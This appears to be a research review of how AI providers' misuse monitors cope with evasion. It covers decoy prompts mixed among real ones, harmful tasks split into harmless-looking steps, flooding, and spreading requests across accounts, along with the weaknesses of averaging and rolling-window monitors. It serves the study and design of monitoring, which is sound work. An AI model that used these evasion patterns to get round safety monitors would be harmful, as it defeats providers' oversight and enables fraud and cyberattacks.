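For ConfusionPrompt, the classifier saw the whole set of prompts and had to choose the real one. Its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing as the decoys became more fluent. The classifier was BART-large, which has about 400 million parameters. That is tiny by current standards, so a provider could use a much stronger one. Mai and colleagues also proved that under certain conditions an observer can do no better than guess, but the proof covers only an observer who looks at how the details are combined and ignores what the prompts mean.

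SharedRequest tested its decoys with four classifiers that labelled each prompt as real or fake. They scored around 80% when the intermediary chose decoys at random. When the intermediary first filtered out implausible decoys with a small language model, the best classifier's score fell to 63%, or 58% with a larger filtering model. (The text calls this measure F1, which combines precision and recall, but the chart's caption calls it AUC. If it is AUC, guessing would score 50%.) Filtering helped a lot, but the provider could still do somewhat better than chance.

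None of these classifiers had a person's history, because the tests used benchmark questions on subjects such as business, not prompts from real users. This is a serious gap because the observer's best information in the search studies was usually the same person's earlier searches. A provider receiving prompts from ConfusionPrompt would know which account sent them and could compare them with months of earlier conversations.

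SharedRequest may hold up better here because the provider does not know who sent each prompt. SimAttack became far less precise when the observer did not know who had sent each search, so much of SharedRequest's protection could come from anonymity rather than the decoys.

In PromptPET's tests, GPT-4.1 listed the interests in the prompts and did not try to work out which were false. Yang and colleagues leave out of scope an observer who compares an account's prompts over time and looks for contradictions. Such an observer might identify the real interests, because PromptPET picks the subject of each decoy at random. Over several months, a person's real interests would recur, unlike most of the false ones. The tests also stopped at the first message. In a longer conversation, people would normally follow up only on the answer they wanted, which could reveal to the provider which question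 was real.

Yang and colleagues think the law would discourage providers from building systems to undo their users' privacy tools. Ordinary profiling is cheap and easy to deny, but building such a system would be deliberate and could expose a company to legal liability and damage its reputation. This argument is reasonable for advertising but weaker for misuse monitoring, which providers openly say they carry out.

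### An observer who sees only network traffic

Decoy prompts reduced what an observer could infer about a user in one experiment, but the observer was in the position of the user's internet provider, not an AI provider. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that run on a user's own computer and answer a question by searching the web and reading many pages. The internet provider cannot read the question or the encrypted pages, but it can see which websites the program visits and when. A single question leads the program to visit 70 to 140 websites.

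A language model tried to reconstruct the question from the list of websites, and a second model rated how close the reconstruction was on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then had the program research decoy questions alongside the real one, an idea they took from TrackMeNot.

| Decoy questions | Visits kept in order | All visits shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.415 | not applicable |
| One | 0.190 | 0.285 |
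| Three | 0.210 | 0.235 |
| Five | 0.175 | 0.220 |

The first decoy provided most of the protection. Shuffling all the visits made the reconstructions better, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen the defence.

Decoys were less effective at hiding what sort of person the user was. The observer inferred traits from a week of browsing by invented people, and Jeong and colleagues scored its guesses for similarity to the truth. The median score for traits to do with work fell from 0.90 to 0.68. For demographic traits it fell only from 0.44 to 0.41, and for habits and behaviour it did not change. They reran their attack on the mixed traffic but do not describe training an observer to separate out the decoys, so decoys might protect users less against an observer trained that way. Each decoy also requires a full extra research task, and they only partly measured the extra time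 and money this takes.

These results do not apply to the company that runs an AI assistant. The decoys made each question harder to reconstruct by mixing together the websites for different questions. An AI provider receives every prompt in full, so it only has to decide which ones are genuine. Jeong and colleagues consider it a robust defence to send traffic through a VPN or an anonymity network, but that would only hide the websites from an internet provider, not the text of a prompt from the AI company that answers it.

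### Hiding the text itself

ConfusionPrompt and SharedRequest let the provider read the real prompt but are designed to leave the provider unsure which prompt is real. Encryption could in principle give stronger protection by stopping the provider from reading the prompt at all, but computing on encrypted text is far too slow for large models.

*Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) uses protected hardware instead, with decoys as a second layer. The system runs in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed part of a cloud computer whose memory even the computer's operator cannot read. Each user's prompt stays in its own compartment inside that machine. The compartment does the calculations that need the prompt and passes the results to the language model, which combines them with its own to write the answer. The model's side has access to these intermediate numbers and the answer,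 but not to the prompt.

Li and his co-authors worried that somebody might one day reconstruct prompts from the numbers. The compartment therefore also creates fake versions of the prompt, with different names, dates or illnesses, and has the model answer them all. An observer who reconstructed every version would still have to guess which was real. Li and his co-authors proved limits on how often this guess would succeed:

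1 / (1 + λe^(ε+2δ)) ≤ chance of success ≤ 1 / (1 + λe^(−ε−2δ))

Here λ is the number of decoys, ε limits how much more or less likely a decoy can be than the real prompt according to a language model, and δ limits how far that model's probabilities can be from the true ones. With seven perfect decoys, ε and δ are both zero and the observer has a one in eight chance, or 12.5%, of picking out the real prompt. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the upper limit on that chance rises to about 30%.

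Nobody can measure δ exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown. The formula also uses the probability of a prompt in general rather than its probability for a particular person, so it does not cover an observer who knows the user's history. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough statistical information could defeat the decoys, and rely on the hardware to make that information hard to collect.

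The decoys slowed this system only modestly because the graphics processor had capacity to spare. With eight users, seven decoys slowed the writing of answers by about 8%, and 15 decoys slowed it by 15 to 20%. The hardware protection caused more delay. The system was five times as fast as giving every user a separate protected copy of the model, but still much slower than an ordinary service. Much of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the parts of the system, and newer hardware may reduce it.

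People can run ConfusionPrompt or PromptPET without asking the provider, but confidential prompting works only if the provider agrees to run its model inside the protected machine. The provider would also have to stop reading the prompts, and its misuse checks depend on reading them.

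## Why is hiding a prohibited request different from hiding an interest?

In most of the search studies, the observer wanted to know which queries were real. Peddinti and Saxena imagined a search company that filtered out TrackMeNot's queries because decoys would spoil the profile it was building. A misuse monitor does not have to tell real requests from decoys. A request for an AI assistant to write ransomware breaks the provider's rules even if the customer calls it a decoy, and answering it would be just as dangerous as answering a real request.

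The security writer Bruce Schneier made this argument in a blog post in August 2006, the month TrackMeNot came out. He wrote that if the government wants to know who has searched for "al Qaeda recruitment centers", that person's ten thousand other searches won't matter. He imagined a police officer stopping a driver who has left his licence at home. The driver shouts that the car is stolen and there is a body in the trunk, but the officer still asks for the licence. Schneier also found words such as "letterbomb" in TrackMeNot's word list, and pointed out that some decoys would look worse than the user's own searches.

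Decoys can still give a person some deniability. Nautilus' *How to Obfuscate* explains that TrackMeNot makes it harder to say whether a human meant any particular query. This might help someone explain an embarrassing search log, but it is little help against an AI provider, which can refuse a request or close an account without proving what the customer intended. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids both creating malware and intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products, so claiming that a malware request was only meant to confuse the monitor would probably not excuse the customer.

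### What the classifier reads

If a per-request classifier scores a request for ransomware 0.95 out of 1, it will still score it 0.95 when the same account also sends 1,000 questions about cooking, because those questions are not part of the classifier's input. For the same reason, SimAttack's recall did not change with the number of decoys.

Harmless text can make a difference if it is part of the same input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind. They built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind of probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and takes the average:

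score of the prompt = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Averaging token scores across a prompt lets harmless text lower the score of a prompt that contains a harmful request. If ten harmful tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01, even though those ten alone would average 1. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead runs several detectors over the prompt and adds up the highest token score from each, so harmless text cannot lower the result. Another of their probes averages the scores within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average. These probes score single prompts, but a provider judging an account from many requests faces a similar choice between something like an average and something like a maximum.

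An attacker can also reword the harmful request to lower its score. Kramár and colleagues' designs did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to the classifier. Decoys are a separate problem because they leave the harmful request unchanged.

### Five prohibited requests among a thousand

Providers cannot act on every flag, because classifiers also flag harmless requests. This gives decoys a chance of working, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of prohibited requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones, and each result is independent of the others. The table compares three accounts.

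| | Five prohibited requests | Five prohibited and 1,000 ordinary | 1,000 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of flags | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one flag | 99.999% | over 99.999% | 63% |
| Average share of requests flagged | 90% | about 0.5% | 0.1% |

The probability that the classifier misses all five prohibited requests is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so it is almost certain to flag at least one. The ordinary requests cannot lower the chance of a flag, and they raise it very slightly because the classifier may flag some by mistake. OpenAI uses similar reasoning about biological weapons in its safety document for GPT-6 Astra. It is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer of its defences because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help with many steps.

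The honest account has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of receiving no flags, and so a 63% chance of at least one. A provider that banned every flagged account would catch both misusers, but it would also ban most honest customers who used the service this much. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running AI agent tasks. It does not give a reason, but a longer task gives a monitor more chances to make a mistake.

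The provider could instead look at the share of an account's requests that the classifier flags. This protects the honest customer, but the misuser has lowered their share from 90% to about 0.5% by adding ordinary requests. The classifier still flags four or five of the prohibited requests on average, because the ordinary requests affect only the share that the provider calculates afterwards.

A count of flags does not have this weakness. A rule of three or more flags would catch over 99% of these misusers, with or without the ordinary requests, and about 8% of the honest accounts. But a count is unfair to heavy users. A company that sends 10,000 ordinary requests should expect about ten false flags, more than either misuser, while its flagged share is still 0.1%. Providers therefore have a good reason to take the number of requests into account, even though this can make their monitoring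 more sensitive to dilution. (In this example the mixed account's share is still about five times the honest one. Without the ordinary requests, it was 900 times.)

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. One person's prohibited requests are likely to resemble each other, so a classifier that misses the first may miss them all. In the extreme case, where it flags all five or none, the chance of at least one flag is only 90%. False flags probably cluster too. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common requests from people defending their systems. A security professional might therefore get many false flags while most other customers get none, and counting flags would not protect that person.

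Real monitors can have much higher false-positive rates than 0.1%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents at work. When set to flag at most 5% of the harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The probe's recall is close to the invented 90%, but at a 5% false-positive rate, an honest user would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag after 20 tasks, again assuming independence. A provider could choose a stricter threshold and accept a lower recall.

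### Why most alarms are false

Honest accounts matter so much in these calculations because there are so many of them. Researchers who work on intrusion detection, which means using software to spot break-ins on computer networks, described the problem long before AI assistants existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting ten entries, so that two entries in every 100,000 had something to do with an attack. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

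P(attack, given an alarm) = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 66% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 makes an enormous difference, while raising recall from 70% to 100% does little. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks. He also expected staff to start ignoring a system whose alarms were mostly wrong. No experiments had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations suggested that even 50% false alarms would be too many. He assumed the base rate, but his conclusion holds for any rate that is low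 enough.

The classifier in the invented example has the same problem. Suppose it checks a million accounts that each send 1,000 ordinary requests, and 100 of those accounts also send five prohibited requests each. It would raise about a million false flags and 450 correct ones, so roughly one flag in 2,200 would be correct.

Test results can make a monitor look better than this, because test sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore reports what the precision would be if 1%, 5% or 10% of cases were harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a rate of 8%. At that rate, none of the models it tested had both a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of 25% or less. Even the lowest of these assumed rates, 1%, is a hundred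 times the rate of misusers in the invented example.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) instead assumes that a provider can tolerate only a certain number of mistakes, and measures recall when a monitor flags fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but a provider with a million harmless conversations could still have to handle almost 100,000 false flags.

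### A second check

Providers can reduce false flags by rechecking flagged requests with a slower, more accurate system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that needs little compute, screens all of Claude's traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system uses about 1% more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on this system, adds that some of its classifiers assess an answer together with the conversation around it, because a disguised answer can look harmless by itself. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe handles the clear cases and a language model checks only the uncertain ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

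In the invented example, suppose a second check dismisses 99% of the false flags and keeps all the correct ones. About 10,000 false flags would remain alongside the 450 correct ones, so only about 4% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the correct flags would belong to just 100 accounts, usually with four or five each, while hardly any honest account would have more than one. A rule that selects accounts with at least three flags would then catch 99% of the misusers and, on average, less than one honest account in the million. The misusers' ordinary requests would make almost no difference to this result.

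This is too optimistic, because the second check may well wrongly flag the same harmless requests as the first. In the network security tests in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the recommended system, with Gemini 4 as the final check, removed 56% to 75% of the remaining false alarms in each test environment, well short of 99%. Gemini did not discard any of the 127 attacks that the earlier stages had found in three environments, but 102 of those would have gone to human analysts regardless of its output, so only 25 depended on it. A second check also cannot recover an attack that the first one missed, and in the main test the system found only about two thirds of the attacks.

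A provider can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all is useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. But the harm may happen in the meantime. In an example from Pramod and colleagues, an AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, then collects people's passwords and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags the conversation at message 71 has detected the misuse too late to stop it. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the goal.

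### Dilution, decomposition and flooding

Dilution is easily confused with two other ways of getting past a monitor. Suppose a fraudster asks for five phishing emails, and anyone reading the requests would recognise them as phishing. If the fraudster also asks 1,000 questions about cooking, this dilutes the phishing requests. They make up a smaller share of the total, but each is as easy to recognise as before.

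With decomposition, the fraudster never sends a recognisable phishing request. In each of the 582 harmful examples in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker splits the goal into three to thirteen requests, none of which achieves it alone. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) covers attackers who also spread the requests over several accounts.

Schneier's argument is much weaker against decomposition, because there may be no single request with a high score. The monitor then faces part of the profiler's problem, because it has to pick out the requests that belong together, and unrelated ones in between could make this harder. Pramod and colleagues built a separate set of conversations to test this combination, with harmless requests placed at random between the harmful steps.

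Flooding means sending so many harmful-looking messages that whoever checks the alarms cannot keep up. Protesters tried it on the US National Security Agency in 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful*, organisers urged people to send millions of emails with subversive-sounding language, hoping to crash a surveillance system code-named Echelon. Even supporters admitted that the agency would most likely laugh. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested something similar for search, with other people's real queries as the decoys. Many innocent users would then send suspicious searches, which would raise the false-positive rate.

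On an AI service, dilution lowers the share of an account's requests that are flagged, while flooding raises both the share and the number, and the provider can restrict the account without reading every message. A flood from many accounts would be harder to deal with, but Anthropic's policy forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts to avoid detection, and the provider may be able to link the accounts. Most false alarms have nothing to do with flooding. The honest account in the example had a 63% chance of a false alarm without anyone trying to cause one.

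### When the rules depend on purpose

The argument that a monitor need not consider the sender's intent works best for requests that break the rules no matter who sends them. But many rules depend on the circumstances. Anthropic, for example, forbids users to look for security flaws in a system unless they own it or have the owner's permission to test it. A criminal and a security consultant could send identical requests. This may be one reason Anthropic says that a block by its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation.

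In such cases, OpenAI reviews accounts for malicious intent, though it admits that account-level enforcement is a coarse tool. Some of the evidence of intent has to come from the rest of the account, where any decoys would be. Inferring a customer's intent is close to profile inference, so decoys that mislead a profiler might also mislead this kind of monitor.

Both companies run vetted-access programmes for security professionals, so they can base the decision partly on who the customers are and not only on what their conversations suggest. OpenAI also treats higher-risk accounts more strictly, which reduces the need to guess the purpose of each request, but it still has to decide which accounts are higher risk.

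## How well does monitoring of one account hold up when misuse is mixed with ordinary requests?

The example of five prohibited requests among 1,000 ordinary ones used invented figures. Three studies have measured how working monitors perform when harmless requests surround harmful ones. One simulated whole accounts, and the other two used single conversations.

### Simulated accounts

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Harmless users sent only harmless requests, while harmful users sent a mix of harmful and harmless requests in varying proportions. The monitor had to label each user as harmful or harmless.

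The team wrote its own set of harmful multiple-choice questions because existing sets were too tame. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set about knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turn WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, and kept those that Claude refused and weaker models usually got wrong. This left 50 questions on biology, about 1% of those rewritten. The team made another 15 on cybersecurity.

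The harmless requests came from the original WMDP questions. An honest user in this test therefore asks about viruses and hacking tools, and looks much more like a misuser than someone who wants recipes and homework help does. This probably makes the test harder than one with everyday decoys. The test was easy in another respect, because the researchers trained one of their classifiers on a fifth of the requests, which came from the same model as the rest. A real provider would seldom have examples so close to what a misuser will send.

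### Whole questions and pieces of questions

Some of the harmful requests were jailbreak prompts, which ask the whole harmful question in wording meant to overcome the model's refusal. Others were split into harmless-looking pieces. To compare the two, Brown and colleagues first scored requests one at a time, without account history, using Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta.

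| AUC on single requests | Jailbreak prompts | Decomposed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on a fifth of the requests | 0.89 | 0.76 |

After training, the classifier wrongly scored a harmless request above a jailbreak prompt in 11% of pairs, and above a decomposed request in 24%. Decomposition more than doubled the mistakes even without ordinary requests mixed into the account. The gap might be larger if decomposed requests were compared with harmful requests in plain language, since jailbreak prompts are already an attempt to get past a safeguard.

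Better training may not close this gap. The researchers labelled a decomposed request as harmful if it came from a harmful question, whatever the request contained. A biology student might ask some of the same questions, and no classifier can tell identical requests apart. The activations of another Meta model, Llama 3 8B, fit this explanation. Its activations for jailbreak prompts resembled those for the refused questions, while its activations for most decomposed requests resembled those for harmless questions.

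### Keeping the 30 most suspicious requests

A simple way to judge an account, called a rolling window, is to show a model the account's latest requests. Brown and colleagues assumed that the model could read about 30 at once. The method worked well when a large share of a user's requests were harmful. It failed when harmless requests were so common that the harmful ones had dropped out of the latest 30. Even an obviously harmful request has no effect once it leaves the window, whereas in an average it would still count but be outweighed by harmless requests. Many current models can read far more than 30 requests, but any fixed window has the same weakness if the history is long enough.

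The researchers' answer was a stateful monitor that chooses what to keep by score instead of by date:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores every request.
2. The monitor stores the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are. If the user has sent 30 or fewer, it stores them all.
3. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the stored requests, starting with the most suspicious, and looks for a pattern of misuse.
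4. If the judge labels the user as harmful, the monitor blocks that user's further requests.

Once the store is full, a low-scoring question about cooking never enters it, so a thousand such questions would not change what the judge reads. The method is similar to the Google DeepMind probes that use the highest token score in a prompt instead of the average. It also takes fairly little compute, because it needs only one more model call per request and the stored set changes less often than a rolling window.

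The design assumes that harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones. With an AUC of 0.76, roughly 24% of harmless requests would, on average, outscore a given harmful one. In a history with nearly 400 harmless requests, that is about 95, and the monitor keeps only 30 requests. Some harmful requests score much higher than others, and the judge may need only a few, so the monitor can still work. But its resistance to dilution depends heavily on the classifier that scores the requests. With an AUC of 0.99, only about four harmless requests would outscore the harmful one.

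Like counting flags, storing the highest-scoring requests could be unfair to heavy users. If 1% of an honest person's requests look suspicious, only one of the 30 stored requests would look suspicious after 100 requests, but all 30 would after 3,000. The simulated histories stopped at 400 requests, so the study does not show how often the judge would mistake all-day use by a business or a professional for misuse.

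### How much the stored requests helped

The size of the improvement depended on the judge model. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model started out worse but was better at drawing a conclusion from several requests together. Brown and colleagues attributed this to its greater ability to learn from what is in the prompt.

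These figures do not show how much of the gain came from choosing the highest-scoring requests. The 0.76 matches Llama Guard's AUC on single decomposed requests, so the comparison seems to be between judging one request and judging a user. A monitor that reads several requests might do better regardless of how it chooses them. The rolling window would have been the fairer comparison, but the paper gives no AUC for it.

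Dilution still raised false positives substantially for every detector the team tested. Decoys can leave fewer harmful requests among the 30 that the judge reads, which makes the misuser look less suspicious. To keep catching the same share of misusers, the provider has to lower its threshold, and more honest users then score above it even though their own requests have not changed.

An appendix gives the precision of two monitors on decomposed requests when their thresholds are low enough to reach 90% recall.

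| Precision at 90% recall | Least dilution | Most dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one request at a time | 15.6% | below 0.1% |
| Judging the stored requests | 18.7% | 17.4% |

(The paper also lists a "false-positive rate" for each test, but the numbers are the share of flags that were wrong, which is 100% minus the precision.)

At the levels of dilution in between, the stored-evidence monitor's precision varied from 13.0% to 18.4%, with no steady trend. Taken at face value, this means that dilution did the monitor very little damage, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that it raised false positives for every detector. There are good reasons not to rely on the table:

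- When the monitor judges single requests, precision falls largely because harmful requests become rarer. That would happen to any monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate.
- The paper does not state what share of the simulated users were harmful. A monitor that flagged everybody would have a precision equal to that share, so it is unclear how much better 17% or 18% is than flagging everybody.
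- With the most dilution, a harmful user with 400 requests would on average have sent less than one harmful request. Unless this test used longer histories, many of the "harmful" users had done nothing for a monitor to find.

The AUC figures are a better guide because they do not depend on how common harmful users are. An AUC of 0.86 means that in 14% of pairs of one harmless and one harmful user, the harmless user looks more suspicious. That error rate is far too high for automatic bans when misuse is rare, but such a monitor could still help a provider choose which accounts to examine more closely. Brown and colleagues conclude that decomposition can still often get past this kind of monitor.

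### Harmless requests inside one conversation

The Oxford benchmark from Pramod and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because it contains two versions of the same 582 harmful tasks. In both versions, an AI agent carries out a task that has been split into smaller steps. One version also includes harmless requests between the harmful steps, which lengthens the average conversation from 30 messages to 42. Google's Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, wrote the agent's messages and invented the results of its actions.

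The team tested 14 ways of prompting a language model to act as a monitor, first with Gemma 4 and then with Alibaba's Qwen3.6. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a limit that a few monitors could not meet. The insertions lowered recall for all the others, but only by one to five percentage points with Gemma and two to five with Qwen. With Gemma, AUC changed by at most 0.012.

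The table shows three of the monitors running on Gemma. Readers can calculate recall with insertions from the published results for the plain version and for both versions together.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall without insertions | Recall with insertions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 80.7% | about 76% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the tasks together | 97.5% | about 94% |
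| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 95.3% | about 93% |

The monitor that reads one message at a time lost the most recall. It has no memory, so an inserted request cannot change how it scores the harmful steps, and its loss must have another cause. Gemma wrote new agent messages for the version with insertions, so the agent may have described its harmful actions differently. The recall figures also exclude conversations in which a second model found no concretely harmful action, which numbered 70 without insertions and 35 with them. Such differences could account for much of the other monitors' small loss too, so the inserted requests could have had almost no effect.

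A small effect is expected because each monitor flags a conversation as soon as any message scores above the threshold, and later harmless messages cannot remove the flag. In 94 of the 582 conversations, two neighbouring requests were also nearly identical, often because the harmless task began with the same kind of research as the harmful one, so the inserted requests did little to disguise the misuse.

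Memory helped even without insertions. On all nine models that ran both types of monitor, the one that read the whole conversation and judged the tasks together had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the one that read single messages.

### What the Oxford test leaves out

The test probably understates how many honest users these monitors would flag. Inserting requests made the harmful conversations longer, but the harmless ones used for comparison stayed at about 28 messages, which left fewer chances for false alarms. A fairer test would also have included honest users who hold long conversations about many unrelated topics, since a provider would have to tell them apart from misusers who send decoys.

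Allowing a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations is also generous. Pramod and colleagues considered a limit of 2%, but most of the main monitors running on Gemma had no threshold that met it, because they gave the highest possible score to more than 2% of harmless conversations. A provider with millions of honest customers would need a limit far below 2%, or a second check.

Insertions did not make the timing much worse either. With insertions, the best monitor on Gemma raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in 48% of harmful conversations. Compared with the plain version, this share fell by up to five points or rose by up to three, depending on the monitor. The best monitor first picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation, then uses them and the user's opening request to judge how suspicious the agent's behaviour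 is. This is a little like storing the 30 most suspicious requests.

Most of the badly timed flags were too early. Of the 21 early flags the team examined from both versions, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message that the agent had not yet sent. A provider might find such a warning useful, but blocking people at that stage would also stop some who were doing nothing wrong.

These are single conversations, and an account can contain thousands of them over many months. The benchmark also comes with a warning that good results do not show "robustness to an intentional adversary". Its harmless requests were inserted at random and were not adjusted in response to what the monitor caught. Someone who sends decoys on purpose is an intentional adversary, so the small losses in this test are not evidence that deliberate dilution would fail.

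### A recognisable request among long harmless ones

The Oxford test of inserted requests used only decomposed tasks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) included a type of conversation with a single harmful request among long messages about other things. Each conversation contained eight user messages. The harmful conversations had harmless counterparts with the same number of messages and similar topics, so a monitor could not simply flag the longer conversation.

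The team compared monitors that follow changes in a conversation with monitors that read all of it. One change they measured was drift, meaning how far the conversation had moved from the user's opening request.

| Monitor | AUC on this type of conversation |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of drift, information disclosed and change in refusals | 0.26 |
| Highest drift at any point | 0.79 |
| Drift over a sliding window | 0.88 |
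| CRA-Net, the team's trained monitor | 0.97 |
| Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard, reading the whole conversation | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.26 means the monitor usually rated the harmless conversation as more dangerous, which is much worse than guessing. The long harmless messages had made drift a poor signal. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, a similar classifier from Alibaba, made no ranking mistakes, even without training on these conversations. They could read the harmful request itself, and eight exchanges were short enough to read in full.

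CRA-Net did nearly as well, but only after training on examples of this type. Without those examples, three versions scored between 0.46 and 0.76. It had apparently learned to recognize these particular conversations, and a provider might not have seen a misuser's style of padding before.

These results support the argument that surrounding a recognisable request with harmless text does not hide it from a monitor that reads the request. They are weaker evidence of how often a monitor would catch such requests in practice, because the test set contained only around 80 conversations of this type, all generated from templates. The perfect scores also suggest that the test was too easy to reveal differences between good and very good monitors.

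The same study also tested monitors on attacks written by people, in which users gradually led up to a harmful request. Llama Guard's AUC fell to 0.695 on this set, from 0.996 across all five types of generated conversation, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. The human-written set did not test dilution, and its harmless conversations came from a different source, which may have made them easier or harder to recognise. Still, a monitor can do almost perfectly on generated text and much worse on human-written text, and most of the evidence about dilution comes from generated text.

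### Older models and real accounts

Brown and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The large difference between their two judges suggests that a stronger judge makes better use of stored requests. Better scoring would help too. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe for cyber misuse on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' work. When the probe ran on an extra graphics processor, it slowed output for 64 simultaneous users by only 0.6%. The probe scores passages rather than accounts, but a monitor that stores evidence must use such scores to select what to keep. A better classifier would not solve the problem of harmful tasks split into requests that an honest person might also send.

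The simulated users are a more serious limitation. Brown and colleagues made each history by drawing requests at random, so their honest users had no jobs, hobbies or unfinished projects to explain what they asked. Real accounts contain this information, and a monitor might use it to recognize that a series of alarming questions belongs to a university course, or that several innocent-looking questions serve the same fraud. A skilled misuser could also choose decoys that supply an innocent explanation, but none of the three studies tested this.

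Nobody appears to have published a test of dilution on a live provider's system. Pramod and colleagues state that they did not probe one, and the other two studies also used their own data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combine several classifiers with account reviews and human judgement. They may have better models than any these researchers used, but they need far lower false-positive rates. We therefore cannot tell from the published results whether a real provider would catch more or fewer diluted accounts than the monitors in these tests.

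In all their results, Brown and colleagues also assume that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to that user. They acknowledge that a determined misuser could switch between accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* addresses this problem by comparing activity across many accounts.

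## What does comparing many accounts add?

A monitor that judges accounts one at a time can use only the requests from the account it is judging. Suppose a provider reviews any account with at least three flagged requests, and one person controls six accounts with two flagged requests each. That person has sent twelve flagged requests, but no account has enough to be reviewed.

An account diluted with decoys still contains all the evidence of misuse, and a monitor that stores the 30 most suspicious requests may find it. If the evidence is spread over several accounts, however, each history holds only a piece of it, and scoring the requests more accurately does not combine the pieces. Brown and colleagues, who tested the monitor with 30 stored requests, point out that switching accounts takes effort, because each new one has to be set up and may need another payment method or identity check.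 They suggest that providers make disposable accounts harder to get.

A provider can try to work out which accounts belong together, or it can compare requests across accounts without knowing who owns them. The second approach can work because related requests may be similar. As Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains, a prompt that "may seem benign on its own" can form a clear pattern when hundreds of accounts send versions of it.

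### Grouping requests by meaning

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, from May 2026, describes a monitor that compares requests in this way while users wait for their answers. Davis Brown, the lead author of the study with the stored requests, built it with a partly different team. It works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads each new request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
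2. An embedding model turns the same text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system compares this list with the centre of each existing group of requests, which may come from any account. If one is close enough, the request joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
3. Each group keeps a list of its suspicious entries, without duplicates and with the most suspicious at the top. When enough evidence has built up, the system passes the top entries to a language model. It also does this when the new request is highly suspicious by itself, but not suspicious enough for an immediate refusal.
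4. The language model looks for a harmful project that runs through several conversations, and the system then allows or refuses the new request.

The rule for "enough evidence" matters most for decoys. It adds up only the highest scores in the group and requires a minimum number of entries above a certain score, so low-scoring harmless requests cannot hide the suspicious ones, as with the monitor that stores 30 requests. Requests about cooking would probably not join the group, because they have a different meaning.

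The instructions for the language model also warn that attackers "may mix in benign distractors". They tell the model to treat similar evidence from several conversations as stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions security flaws.

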